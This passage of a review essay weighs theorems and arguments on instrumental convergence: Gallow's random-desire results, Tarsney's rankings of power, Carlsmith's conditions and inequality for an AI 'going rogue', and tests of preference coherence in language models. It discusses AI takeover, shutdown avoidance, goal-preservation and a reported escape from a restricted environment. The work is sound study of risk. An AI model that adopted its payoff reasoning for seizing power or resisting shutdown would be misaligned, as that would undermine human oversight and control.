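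The fifth objection, the "wise fool problem", which has since been dropped, was that the models treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but simple enough for a basic reinforcement learning model to describe. Dropping it was probably an improvement, because a theorem about optimal behavior applies no matter how complicated the thinking behind that behavior is.

In the working paper, Thorstad also criticizes Benson-Tilsen and Soares's Bit Universe, pointing out that designers could give the region where people live a large weight, and the agent would then move resources into it. This is true of the model, but assigning a weight in a formula is much easier than getting a trained system to care about people.

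### Random desires in one-step choices

Thorstad doubts that an AI system's goals would be anything like a random draw. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants that they would be and asks what follows. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia that is perfectly rational and whose desires are completely unknown. Each complete way that things could turn out, which Gallow calls a world, gets a number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. The numbers are random and meet three conditions:

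- every world has the same expected number, μ;
- a number is as likely to be a given amount above μ as the same amount below it;
- the number for one world carries no information about the numbers for others.

Gallow focuses on "grand world" decisions, in which the description of each world includes what Sia chose. Sia can therefore care about how it reaches a result as well as the result itself. For example, if Sia wants to calculate digits of pi, it may prefer not to stop calculating to turn people into raw material.

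In a single choice between any two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is seizing power and the other is tending a garden. For any set of desires that favors the first act, we can reflect every world's value around μ, so that a world 3 above μ becomes 3 below it. The reflected desires favor the second act and are just as likely as the originals.

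A bias can appear when there are three or more acts. If an act's result is certain, its expected utility is the utility of a single world. If the result is uncertain, its expected utility is an average over several worlds, and averages tend to be less extreme. An act whose result is certain is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst.

If the utilities of the worlds are normally distributed, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to √(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …), where the *p*s are the probabilities of the worlds the act might lead to. The square root is 1 if the act is certain to lead to one world, and about 0.71 if a fair coin toss decides between two. In Gallow's illustration, the chances that Sia chooses each of three acts with different spreads are 38, 33 and 29 percent.

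These one-step biases have limits. No act can have more than an even chance of being the best, because it has to beat every rival, and it beats any single rival only half the time. Gallow also proves that each of *n* acts has at least a 1/2^(*n*−1) chance of being the best, which is 25 percent for three acts and 12.5 percent for four.

The bias toward certainty doesn't clearly favor seeking power. A system that enhances its own mind will find its later choices harder to predict, and the outcome of a plan to eliminate humanity depends on how people respond.

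### Random desires in choices with several steps

Larger biases appear when Sia makes a series of choices. Suppose a new prize is available each day, and taking one ends the game. There are as many plans as prizes, and only one plan takes the first prize. If each prize is equally likely to be Sia's favorite, the probability that Sia waits on the first day is 80 percent with five prizes and 99 percent with a hundred. Gallow's result agrees with the earlier theorems because counting plans here gives the same answer as counting lasting outcomes in an MDP.

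Gallow finds a similar bias toward keeping one's desires, which Bostrom also predicted. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Keeping its desires is better if Sia prefers either of the two worlds it can then reach to the world it gets by changing them. If the values Sia assigns to the three worlds have the same distribution, this happens two-thirds of the time.

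Some philosophers also dispute this item on Bostrom's list. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to pursue a goal it has, because by then it no longer has that goal. If so, rationality doesn't require an agent to protect its goals. Gallow's calculation is still useful for prediction, since Sia compares the possible futures using its present desires, before giving any of them up.

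An agent biased toward having more choices is not necessarily biased toward survival. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most plans begin with a round of roulette. Even if the game allows only two rounds, and Sia's desires have independent normal distributions with the same spread, it plays the first round about 64 percent of the time. Random desires are no more likely to rank death low than high, so the result seems strange because people assume that Sia would mind dying.

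Gallow concludes that Sia would be biased toward leaving less to chance, keeping its desires and having more choices later. He finds no general bias toward survival, resources, technology or a better mind, although the bias toward more choices may favor these in particular decisions. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". For example, people asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very few will say either.

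Gallow therefore rejects Bostrom's suggestion that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of building a superintelligence. His results are less reassuring about particular situations, because the odds can be extreme when one action ends all further choices and another leaves hundreds open. The results can't show how often an AI system would be in such a situation, since Gallow assigns probabilities to desires and not to the decisions an agent might face.

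### Ranking options by power

Tarsney defends part of the convergence thesis with weaker assumptions about goals than Gallow's. The agent maximizes expected utility as it moves through a finite decision tree that ends in one of several outcomes. Its utility function is random, and swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely function. Every range of utility functions is possible, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. The utilities needn't be independent or symmetrical around an average.

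Each strategy produces a lottery over the final outcomes, so a position in the tree can be described by the set of lotteries it makes available. Power is the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney compares four definitions of "wider", each of which gives a prediction about the choice between a more powerful and a less powerful position.

| Sense of power | The stronger position's lotteries | Chance that a random agent chooses it |
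|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Include all of the weaker position's and some others | More than 50 percent |
| Interiority | Extend beyond the weaker position's in every direction | Practically 100 percent |
| Permuted inclusion | Include a relabeled copy of the weaker position's and some others | At least 50 percent |
| Permuted interiority | Extend beyond a relabeled copy in every direction | More than 50 percent |

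Survival usually adds power by inclusion, because a surviving agent can do nothing, which leads to roughly the same lottery as being destroyed, and it has other options too. Free information adds power, or at least never reduces it, since the agent can ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power are closer to cases of interiority if they help with every goal, though Tarsney admits that this assumption is an idealization.

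Gallow finds it uninteresting that power is valuable if power just means an ability to pursue one's ends without sacrifice, since birthday candles are also useful if they require no sacrifice. Tarsney replies that his results also cover what agents will sacrifice for power. If one position is more powerful than another in the sense of interiority, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

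In most real choices, however, each option rules out something that another leaves open. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. His proof compares two kinds of control. Suppose there are four possible outcomes:

- In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a 1/3 chance each.
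- In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with a 1/6 chance each.

An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 should rule out the bad one, which gives it an expected utility of 1, rather than boost a good one, which gives it 5/6. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 should boost the good one, which gives it 1/2, rather than rule out a bad one, which gives it 1/3. The better option therefore depends on how many of the outcomes the agent likes. Unless we know which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which position a random agent will probably prefer.

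This example also shows how Tarsney's assumptions differ from Gallow's. With four outcomes, ruling one out is better exactly when the worst outcome is further below the average of the four than the best is above it. Gallow assumes that desires are symmetrical around μ, which makes this as likely as the reverse. Tarsney doesn't, so the odds could be anything. Neither has made a mathematical error, but they describe ignorance about an agent's goals differently, and neither description comes from evidence about AI systems.

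They also differ on what counts as an outcome. If every outcome includes a record of what the agent chose, as in Gallow's grand worlds, two different choices never lead to the same lottery. One set of lotteries then can't include the other, so inclusion and interiority no longer rank the choices. Tarsney considers a related case, an agent that intrinsically dislikes seeking power. He accepts that we then can't be certain what it will do, but argues that an agent we know nothing about is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. That is reasonable for goals that nobody influenced, but much less so for systems whose developers try to train them to dislike seeking power.

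### Near-absolute power

Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximizes expected utility can do no better than to have it, whatever the agent's goal, so the problem of ranking different kinds of power disappears. Tarsney argues that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, and he therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining it. This raises the question of how capable an agent must be to have that chance. Instrumental convergence may predict little about AI agents in a world of many competing powers, where even the strongest are far from absolute power and pursuing it is risky.

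The prediction that an agent will seek power gets stronger as its chance of success rises. Suppose there are very many outcomes, with independent utilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent can accept one particular outcome or make a bid for absolute power. With probability *p* the bid succeeds and the agent gets its favorite outcome, worth almost 1. Otherwise it gets some other particular outcome. The share of agents that make the bid is (1 + *p*)/2, which is 50 percent when success is impossible, 55 percent when *p* is 0.1, and 95 percent when *p* is 0.9. The even odds in Gallow's one-step choices correspond to a *p* of 0, and Tarsney's temptation of absolute power corresponds to a *p* of 1.

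Real systems would differ from this model because neither failure nor an ordinary future is a random draw. Suppose an agent values a successful bid for absolute power at 1, a failed bid at 0, and its future without a bid at 0.95. It should make the bid only if its chance of success is above 95 percent. If it values its future without a bid at 0.2, a 21 percent chance is enough. An agent that already expects to get most of what it wants therefore has much less reason to gamble, even though absolute power would still help it.

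### From an incentive to a catastrophe

Other recent work also distinguishes having an incentive from acting on it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that AI systems might want power, but not enough to seek human extinction. They compare such systems to states, which seek power but don't destroy all their rivals, perhaps because they give at least some weight to the people living in those rival states.

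*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid Gallow's criticism by arguing, without any probability distribution over goals, that people's ability to override an agent disadvantages it whatever it wants. But the paper concedes that knowing an incentive's direction but not its size isn't enough for a prediction. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) calls assumptions about how rewards are distributed "the known weak point" of the power-seeking theorems. It avoids them by using a person's own utility function to measure how much power that person loses.

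Thorstad, Gallow and Tarsney agree about most of this, and their conclusions sound different partly because they set different standards of proof. Thorstad wants an argument strong enough to justify the attention that governments and funders now give to existential risk from AI, and finds that the theorems don't provide one. Gallow asks whether catastrophe is the default outcome. Tarsney says that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking tendencies in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. All three could be right, because an argument that fails to show that disaster is likely can still give people a reason to take precautions. But the theorems can't supply the probability needed to decide how large those precautions should be.

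The theorems also don't show that an agent that gains power must take it from people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the order in his sense. But if people want different things and won't give way, one person can only have the power to get an outcome if the others can't prevent it. An agent with near-absolute power over the world would then leave people with very little. Tarsney's results predict the most when that much power is available, which is also when seeking power is closest to disempowering humanity. An agent might still not seek such power if it wanted people to remain in control and cared how that came about, because taking control from them wouldn't get it what it wanted.

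## Whether the assumptions set a capability threshold

Different versions of the power-seeking argument make different assumptions about the agent, and some of these assumptions are much easier to meet than others. Some defenders of the argument say that the theory only ever concerned superintelligence, so nothing that weaker systems do can refute it, but this is true of only some versions.

### What each assumption requires

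| Assumption | Systems that meet it | Threshold it implies |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's policy is exactly optimal | Programs for tiny problems such as tic-tac-toe, but no physical agent in a complex world | Out of reach, if the conclusion really needs the assumption |
| People can't find costly inconsistencies in the agent's choices | Systems that beat people at finding their own mistakes, probably well above human level | High, and relative to who is watching |
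| Some utility function fits the agent's behavior | Everything, including a robot that only twitches | None |
| Changing a parameter redirects the agent from one set of outcomes to another | Possibly quite modest systems | Low, with a tendency that grows gradually |
| The agent has a good chance of near-absolute power | Very capable systems, or weaker ones in a world that is easy to take over | Depends on circumstances as well as ability |

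If defenders of the argument can dismiss any evidence about today's models because the models aren't optimal, then the optimal-policy theorems don't apply to superintelligence, which wouldn't be exactly optimal either. Any capability threshold comes from the added premise that very capable agents resemble optimal ones in avoiding shutdown. An agent has to understand its situation and care about its task to avoid shutdown, but it needn't be superintelligent.

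Arbital's version of the coherence argument is about systems well above human level, because it compares the agent's ability to find its own mistakes with that of the people watching it. A chatbot that contradicts itself is therefore not a counterexample. Grace's version could also apply to weaker systems. Grace expects incoherent preferences to give an agent incentives to reform them, and a fairly weak agent could respond to those incentives if it had goals and noticed the conflict. This implies a gradual trend toward coherence, which researchers can look for in existing systems.

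Every system fits some utility function, so assuming that a system fits one sets no capability threshold, but it also gives no basis for predicting what the system will do. The fit also isn't evidence that a system has passed the coherence threshold, since, as Grace points out, an observer may be able to rationalize incoherent behavior as coherent.

Retargetability is the hardest assumption to reconcile with the claim that the theory was only about superintelligence, because even the agent that chose at random among a thousand outcomes avoided shutdown as often as a perfect maximizer. If modest systems readily accept shutdown whatever their task, they don't meet the theorem's conditions, and its defenders need a reason to expect that stronger systems will.

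An agent's chance of gaining near-absolute power depends partly on the rest of the world. The same system might have a good chance where computer security is weak and no chance where equally capable rivals are watching for an attempt. People can therefore raise the capability threshold without changing the system. A system can also cross the threshold without becoming smarter, for example if its owners put it in charge of more infrastructure.

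The capability threshold also depends on what the argument concludes. An agent needs far less ability to disable a timer that would end its task early than to disempower humanity, which is the outcome in the strong version of the thesis, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Someone who counts disabling the timer as confirming the strong version, and then explains the absence of larger acts by saying that models are still too weak, would be treating two claims with very different thresholds as one.

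### The best case for the defense

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares are among the co-authors. One of its main claims is that artificial superintelligence "is very likely to exhibit goal-oriented behavior". The essay defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including scientific, economic and military ones. No chatbot of 2023 came close to that, so their harmless behavior doesn't contradict the claim. The claim also doesn't require exact optimality, so it can apply to systems that could exist.

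A prediction can be sound even if it applies only above a certain level. If an engineer predicts that a bridge will collapse under a 40-ton truck, years of cars crossing it safely don't show that the engineer was wrong. But the prediction would be much less useful if the engineer refused to name a weight, or named one only after the collapse.

MIRI's examples also suggest why there might be little warning. According to Bensinger and colleagues, Go programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. AlphaGo Zero, a later DeepMind program, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days. If planning in the real world improved that quickly, few systems might be capable enough to show a tendency to seek power but too weak to do much harm.

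Go may be a poor guide to language models, though. Since 2023, developers have released many models of intermediate ability, and people have used them for a wide range of tasks. Bensinger and colleagues also expect weak AI systems to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills. If so, different systems will probably cross different parts of the threshold at different times, and some signs of goal-oriented behavior should appear before superintelligence.

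A defender could also say that weak systems behave well because an attempt to gain power would fail. A sensible agent that wants power but has no chance of getting it won't try. This is consistent with the theory, but an agent that doesn't want power won't try either, so a defender who gives this explanation can't also count weak systems' harmless behavior as evidence for the theory.

### The charge of moving the goalposts

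The opposing view is that the thesis was never clear enough to have a capability threshold. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that people have used the term so loosely that the thesis may not have made any meaningful predictions. Arepo suspects that no definition can fix this. On the most charitable reading Arepo can find, the thesis made predictions, but much worse ones than a good high-level model of AI behavior should produce. Arepo thinks the thesis still has a lot of unstated influence on forecasts of AI takeover.

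Arepo also argues that the thesis is one of many sweeping predictions made before there was any evidence, and that such predictions have rarely come true. This is a reason to start out skeptical, but it can't show which version of the thesis is wrong. Arepo, who doesn't claim to be an expert, recommends replacing the concept with a framework better supported by evidence.

Examples of the looseness Arepo describes are easy to find. A commenter defending *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* writes in one place that the thesis should be informative about any likely superintelligence, however alien, and in another that it applies to all rational agents. These groups differ, because a superintelligence might not be rational in the relevant sense and a rational agent can be far from superintelligent.

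Another commenter there argued that AI systems will plausibly have preferences that lead them to preserve those preferences, because humans are roughly like this, nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that are different, and current systems already seem to be a bit like this. The paper's defender found this plausible, but said it had a narrower scope and relied on more assumptions than Omohundro and Bostrom might want. The argument also relies on evidence from existing systems, so anyone who uses it has to accept evidence from those systems against it as well.

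Arepo's criticism works well against the bare claim that advanced AI will seek power, but less well against the more precise versions. In Arepo's summary of the thesis, an AI has to optimize to achieve its goals reliably, and the optimal states for arbitrary agents are unlikely to leave humans in control. Turner and Tadepalli's results don't require the agent to optimize, and Tarsney states openly when his results stop making predictions. A version that is too vague to predict anything can't also make wrong predictions, so critics have to assess each version separately.

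It is also hard to say who moved the goalposts. Someone who has always held Bostrom's view, which was mainly about superintelligence, doesn't have to defend Omohundro's broader one. But a community can move the goalposts even if none of its members changes their mind, by citing the broad version to show how general the danger is and the narrow version when evidence comes in.

### Counting evidence in both directions

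Both sides of this dispute must apply the same standard to harmless and misbehaving models. Anyone who dismissed harmless early models as below the threshold must explain why misbehavior by later models counts. If someone instead treated the harmless models as evidence against the argument, they must accept the later misbehavior as evidence for it.

The rule follows from probability theory. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that a certain kind of model tends to seek power, and that a test would find misbehavior 30 percent of the time if it does and 10 percent of the time if it doesn't. If the test finds misbehavior, the probability of the tendency rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75 percent. If the test finds none, the probability falls to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.9), or about 44 percent. Whenever one possible result would raise the probability, another must lower it. If the model is so weak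 that it would behave the same way with or without the tendency, neither result changes the probability.

The two changes needn't be the same size. In this example, it would take five independent harmless results to outweigh one case of misbehavior. So it is reasonable to pay more attention to the misbehavior, but not to ignore the harmless results.

One can consistently dismiss the early models and count the later ones by holding that models crossed the threshold in between, as long as the threshold is defined by something other than the misbehavior itself. Soares's threshold, the ability to finish long tasks, meets this requirement. By that standard, today's language-model agents are a fairer test than the chatbots of 2023, but if they carry out long tasks without seeking power, that must count against the argument. A test in which a model gives one short answer provides little evidence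 for or against the theory.

Critics also can't count friendly chatbots as evidence that AI won't seek power while attributing every bad incident to imitation, since imitation could explain both. They can still argue that a particular incident had an innocent cause, such as a badly written instruction, if they are equally willing to look for such causes when a model behaves well.

The Hugging Face incident is a test of this rule. A commenter on Shah's post, apparently Yudkowsky, cited it as evidence that training produces coherent agents, while Arepo criticizes using instrumental convergence to explain it. To apply the rule, each would have to say what they would have concluded if the systems had stayed inside their restricted environment.

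### A threshold that researchers can measure

Some theorems about capable agents do state how capable the agent has to be. In *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, Nayebi (2026) asks what an agent must contain if it does a task well, however its developers built it. The answers are about knowledge, not power, and they apply to agents whose *regret*, or shortfall from the best available policy, stays within a limit.

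As Nayebi recounts, Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that certain agents must contain a model of how their environment works. Their theorem assumes that the agent sees its whole environment, never acts at random, and has at least a specified fraction of the best achievable chance of success on every goal in a rich family of multi-step tasks. Nayebi's own theorems allow agents that act partly at random, see only part of their environment, and do badly on some goals, as long as their average shortfall is small.

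The proof turns predictions into bets. Suppose two situations look identical now but differ in what happened earlier. In one, an event has a 90 percent chance of occurring, and in the other, 10 percent. The agent encounters both equally often and wins 1 point for betting correctly on whether the event will occur. An agent that remembers which situation it is in can average 0.9. An agent that doesn't remember has to bet the same way in both, so it averages 0.5 however it bets. Any agent that scores less than 0.4 below the best average must therefore have kept some memory of what happened earlier.

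Such results depend on the tasks as well as the score. Nayebi shows that an agent can succeed at one-step goals without a model of the world. For example, a thermostat can control a room's temperature just by switching the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm.

A similar condition for shutdown is easy to write in a very simple case. Suppose an agent gets at most 1 point per task, and 0 if it shuts down before finishing. If it shuts down early in a fraction *q* of its tasks, it can average at most 1 − *q*. An agent that averages 0.9 must stay on until it finishes in at least 90 percent of its tasks. This condition doesn't depend on optimality or superintelligence, and researchers could check whether a given system meets it. But the result comes entirely from the scoring. If stopping on request earned full marks, an agent could stop whenever it was asked and still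 average 1.

### Carlsmith's prerequisites

Joe Carlsmith's *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025) is one of the most detailed attempts to say when the prediction of power-seeking should apply to real AI systems. Carlsmith asks what it would take for an AI system to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in harmful ways that nobody intended. He thinks his earlier work was too vague about how instrumental convergence leads to such behavior, and he divides the conditions for it into three groups.

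To meet the *agency prerequisites*, a system must be able to search for plans, choose between them by some criteria and carry them out. Its behavior in the case at hand must come from this planning, since a language model might be able to plan without its output depending on a plan. It must also stick to the plan long enough to complete it, and its search must include at least one plan for going rogue.

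The *motivation prerequisites* are that the system cares at least a little about outcomes in the world and that it cares about them over a long enough period. A system that has ten minutes to finish a programming task might benefit in principle from hacking into more computers, but it may not have time.

The *incentive prerequisites* are that going rogue looks better to the system overall than its best alternative. Carlsmith describes this choice in terms of the chance of success and four attitudes, which fit into a simple inequality. Let *p* be the system's estimate of its chance of success, *A* how much it values the power it would gain (ambition), *I* how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get there (inhibition), *F* the value it gives to trying and failing, and *N* the value of its best option that doesn't involve going rogue. The system has an overall incentive to go rogue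 if

*p*(*A* − *I*) + (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking the company's payment system, with about a 50 percent chance of getting away with it. Even if the theft succeeds, the employee will have to live abroad under a false name. Suppose *A* is 100, *I* is 20, *F* is 0 and *N* is 50. The theft is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 62.5 percent, so at 50 percent the employee stays honest. If failure means prison and *F* is −100, the chance has to be above 83 percent. If *I* is 60, no chance of success is high enough. An employee who hates the job, with *N* at 30 and the original values for the rest, would steal the money at any chance above 37.5 percent.

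Two AI systems with the same abilities can differ in whether they seek power because one has a better alternative or stronger inhibitions.

Greater ability still matters because it raises *p*, so the risk of failure deters the system less. It also gives the system more routes to power, so it is more likely to find one that its inhibitions don't rule out. If success is nearly certain and some route is acceptable, the inequality becomes roughly *A* > *N*, and even a slight preference for having power is enough to make the system seek it.

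Carlsmith thinks this explains why so much of the early literature was about a superintelligence with a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. A very weak form of instrumental convergence supports the prediction for such a system, but the details of a system's options and motives matter much more if it might fail. Carlsmith thinks the early literature neglected those details. This version of the threshold defense is better than just appealing to superintelligence, because it explains what changes at the threshold.

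Carlsmith puts the conditions at different levels of capability, however. He thinks existing AI agents already meet many of the agency and motivation prerequisites. He expects future agents to meet them, or something close to them, because companies want systems that can finish a week-long programming project or run a business. He is less sure that agents will have long time horizons, since many useful tasks are short. But some tasks take longer, such as helping a company grow over five years. A system might also develop a long-term concern by accident, as when one trained to be harmless comes to care about preventing harm in the distant future.

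Carlsmith finds the case for the incentive prerequisites much less clear, even for superintelligent agents. He considers it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive strategic advantage if AI improved extremely fast. But he points out that slightly weaker AI systems would already exist by then, and people could have used them to improve computer security and monitor the new system. He thinks it will be much harder to avoid a situation in which humanity depends on many powerful AI agents either choosing not to seek power or being unable to get it.

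Splitting up the conditions also makes them easier to test. A model that behaves well may not have considered going rogue, may care only about the next few minutes, may expect to fail, or may be content with the alternative. Researchers can change one of these at a time, for instance by making a rogue plan more likely to succeed while keeping the task the same. A model that starts to misbehave only when its chances improve fits the inequality. If the model still behaves well when success looks certain, expected failure was not what stopped it from misbehaving.

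### Power-seeking by systems with poor judgment

Carlsmith's prerequisites describe an agent that goes rogue for good reasons by its own standards. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), he explicitly assumed that attempting a takeover is rational from the system's point of view, that the system sees a realistic chance of success, and that its estimate of that chance is reasonably accurate. He noted that one could relax these assumptions.

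Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, relaxes the optimality and coherence assumptions. Taylor argues that models may acquire a tendency to seek power for its own sake. This tendency could come from reinforcement learning, or from the character a model takes on out of the many it has learned to imitate. Models may also be very good at tasks with a clear test of success, such as hacking, but bad at judging whether an action would help with a larger plan. Such a model could succeed at dangerous steps in a plan that never had a plausible chance of working.

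In the inequality, a model like this goes rogue because its estimate of *p* is far too high. Suppose that, with the employee's original numbers, it thinks its chance of success is 90 percent when it is really 1 percent. It will make the attempt and almost certainly fail to gain power, but it may still do a lot of damage. Taylor therefore expects a dangerous period that begins before rational power-seeking becomes a threat. He recommends paying more attention to what Carlsmith calls option control, which means limiting what a system can do instead of relying on its motives.

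In these cases, a model can be dangerous even below the threshold for rational power-seeking, and part of the danger comes from its lack of ability, since better judgment would stop it from attempting hopeless plans. But such cases would be poor evidence for instrumental convergence, because the model would seek power for its own sake rather than as a means to its other goals. An incident can therefore be a good reason to worry about AI without supporting the theorems.

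Uneven abilities might also protect people. According to williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, current AI systems are already somewhat misaligned, and it is largely their weakness at conceptual reasoning that stops them from scheming. Conceptual reasoning is roughly the kind needed for philosophical problems, where nobody can run an experiment or write a proof. On this view, the threshold for scheming has little to do with overall capability, or even with the skills needed to take over, so a model could become far better at programming and hacking without reaching it.

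Taylor's argument and williawa's are compatible because they are about different dangers. If judging whether a long plan makes sense takes conceptual reasoning, as seems likely, the two arguments together imply that models that get better at conceptual reasoning while their other skills stay the same should make fewer misguided attempts at power but scheme deliberately more often.

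## Whether language models become more coherent as they become more capable

If coherence increases with capability, more capable language models should have more consistent preferences and make fewer choices that leave them worse off by their own standards. Grace's version of the coherence argument predicts this trend even in existing models, while Arbital's predicts little about them. If coherence fell steadily as models improved, that would still be some evidence against both versions.

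### Choices between pairs of outcomes

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known evidence that language models become more coherent as they become more capable. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using 500 short descriptions of outcomes such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. The models could answer only "A" or "B". They were usually asked each question ten times, and the options were put in both orders.

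They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Because the answers varied, they gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If the two means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick the better outcome about 84 percent of the time. The fitted utilities predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately.

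More capable models also gave more decisive answers, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of completeness. Their preferences formed fewer of the cycles that a money pump exploits. Among three outcomes, the largest models' preferences formed a cycle less than 1 percent of the time. Random answers would do so a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles.

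Researchers tested whether language models maximize expected utility by asking them about lotteries, such as a 50 percent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. An expected utility maximizer should value this lottery at the average of its utilities for $100 and for nothing. The more capable the model, the closer its utility for a lottery was to the expected utility of the outcomes. This was also true when the models had to judge the probabilities themselves, as with an election whose winner wasn't yet known.

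These results fit the prediction, and they would be surprising if the models were only repeating unconnected opinions. But a decisive model may still not satisfy the completeness axiom, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" has no way to show that it can't compare the options. Better reading comprehension could also explain part of the trend, since a weak model that sometimes misunderstands a description will produce cyclic preferences even if it consistently ranks everything it does understand.

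Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, repeated the test with 20 models, which had to start on whichever task they chose. When the tasks were answering questions from Quora, the rate of cycles fell as general capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. The correlation was −0.60 without the models that strongly favored one position, A or B, whatever the options were. For a set of professional tasks, the correlation was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

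The subject matter also makes a difference. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had models judge which of two long written answers was better. GPT-4o's judgments violated transitivity in 4.7 percent of the cases that could reveal a violation, compared with 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5, which are both newer models.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) comes closest to testing for self-defeating choices. Twelve models chose between investments, each with an expected return and a level of risk. The models nearly always rejected an investment that was worse in both respects, and their rankings were almost perfectly transitive. They were all averse to risk, which is compatible with maximizing expected utility.

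But the models' preferences depended partly on things that shouldn't matter. Moving an option to another place on the menu could change how much a model valued it. Adding a clearly worse third investment could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster found that this mostly changed the strength of a preference rather than its direction, so it affected the choice only when the model was close to indifferent.

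### Order effects and cycles

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a model that picks "A" even when the two options are swapped. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this pattern indicates indifference in a forced choice. GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when the options were a car and $3,000, but it always chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Treating the order effects as ties also made the fitted utilities much more accurate.

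Wang and colleagues count a preference cycle as incoherent whether it comes from favoring options in one position or from inconsistent values. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which compares 30 models, is stricter and holds that a model whose choice flips with the order or labels of the options isn't expressing a preference.

Whether an order effect is harmless depends on how wide a range of prices it covers. Suppose a model picks whichever option is labeled "A" at every price for the car from $2,000 to $6,000. Someone who controls the order of the options could get it to give up the car for $2,000 and then pay $6,000 to get it back. A model that was truly indifferent between the car and $2,000 would prefer $6,000 to the car, so this looks more like one of Thornley's preferential gaps. An experiment that records every order effect as a tie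 can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap.

Cycles can be ambiguous too. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) shows that they can come from mixing several individually consistent rankings. For example, suppose a model ranks three options *x*, *y*, *z* in a third of conversations, *y*, *z*, *x* in another third, and *z*, *x*, *y* in the rest. It will prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*, each two-thirds of the time. The combined answers form a cycle, although no single conversation contains one.

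Nobody can pump money from such a model within a conversation if it keeps one ranking throughout, but if it draws a new ranking for every choice, it will accept all three swaps in a full circle with probability (2/3)³, or about 30 percent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that variable answers aren't irrational by themselves, since a chooser with transitive preferences may make occasional errors or draw on several rankings. Researchers therefore need to know how a model's answers vary within a conversation as well as across separate ones.

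### Changing the outcomes or the setting

A fitted utility function should also predict choices between new outcomes. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. One of these "ladders" runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before.

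When models compared two versions of an outcome directly, they picked the better one 97 percent of the time. Ajayi and colleagues then had models choose between a fixed alternative, such as saving one alligator from death, and each of the seven versions, which form a ladder from worst to best. A model that chooses ordinary happiness over saving the alligator should choose greater happiness over it at least as often. Each model faced 3,000 combinations of a ladder and an alternative, with 20 trials at each step. It passed a combination only if its chance of choosing the ladder's outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

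The 16 model configurations passed 59.5 percent of the time on average. The table gives the pass rates for models that could answer with or without reasoning first.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

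Reasoning helped in five of the six cases, but size had no consistent effect. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in both conditions, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, passed 60 percent of the time. These results count against the idea that coherence rises steadily with capability, but size is a poor guide to capability because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones.

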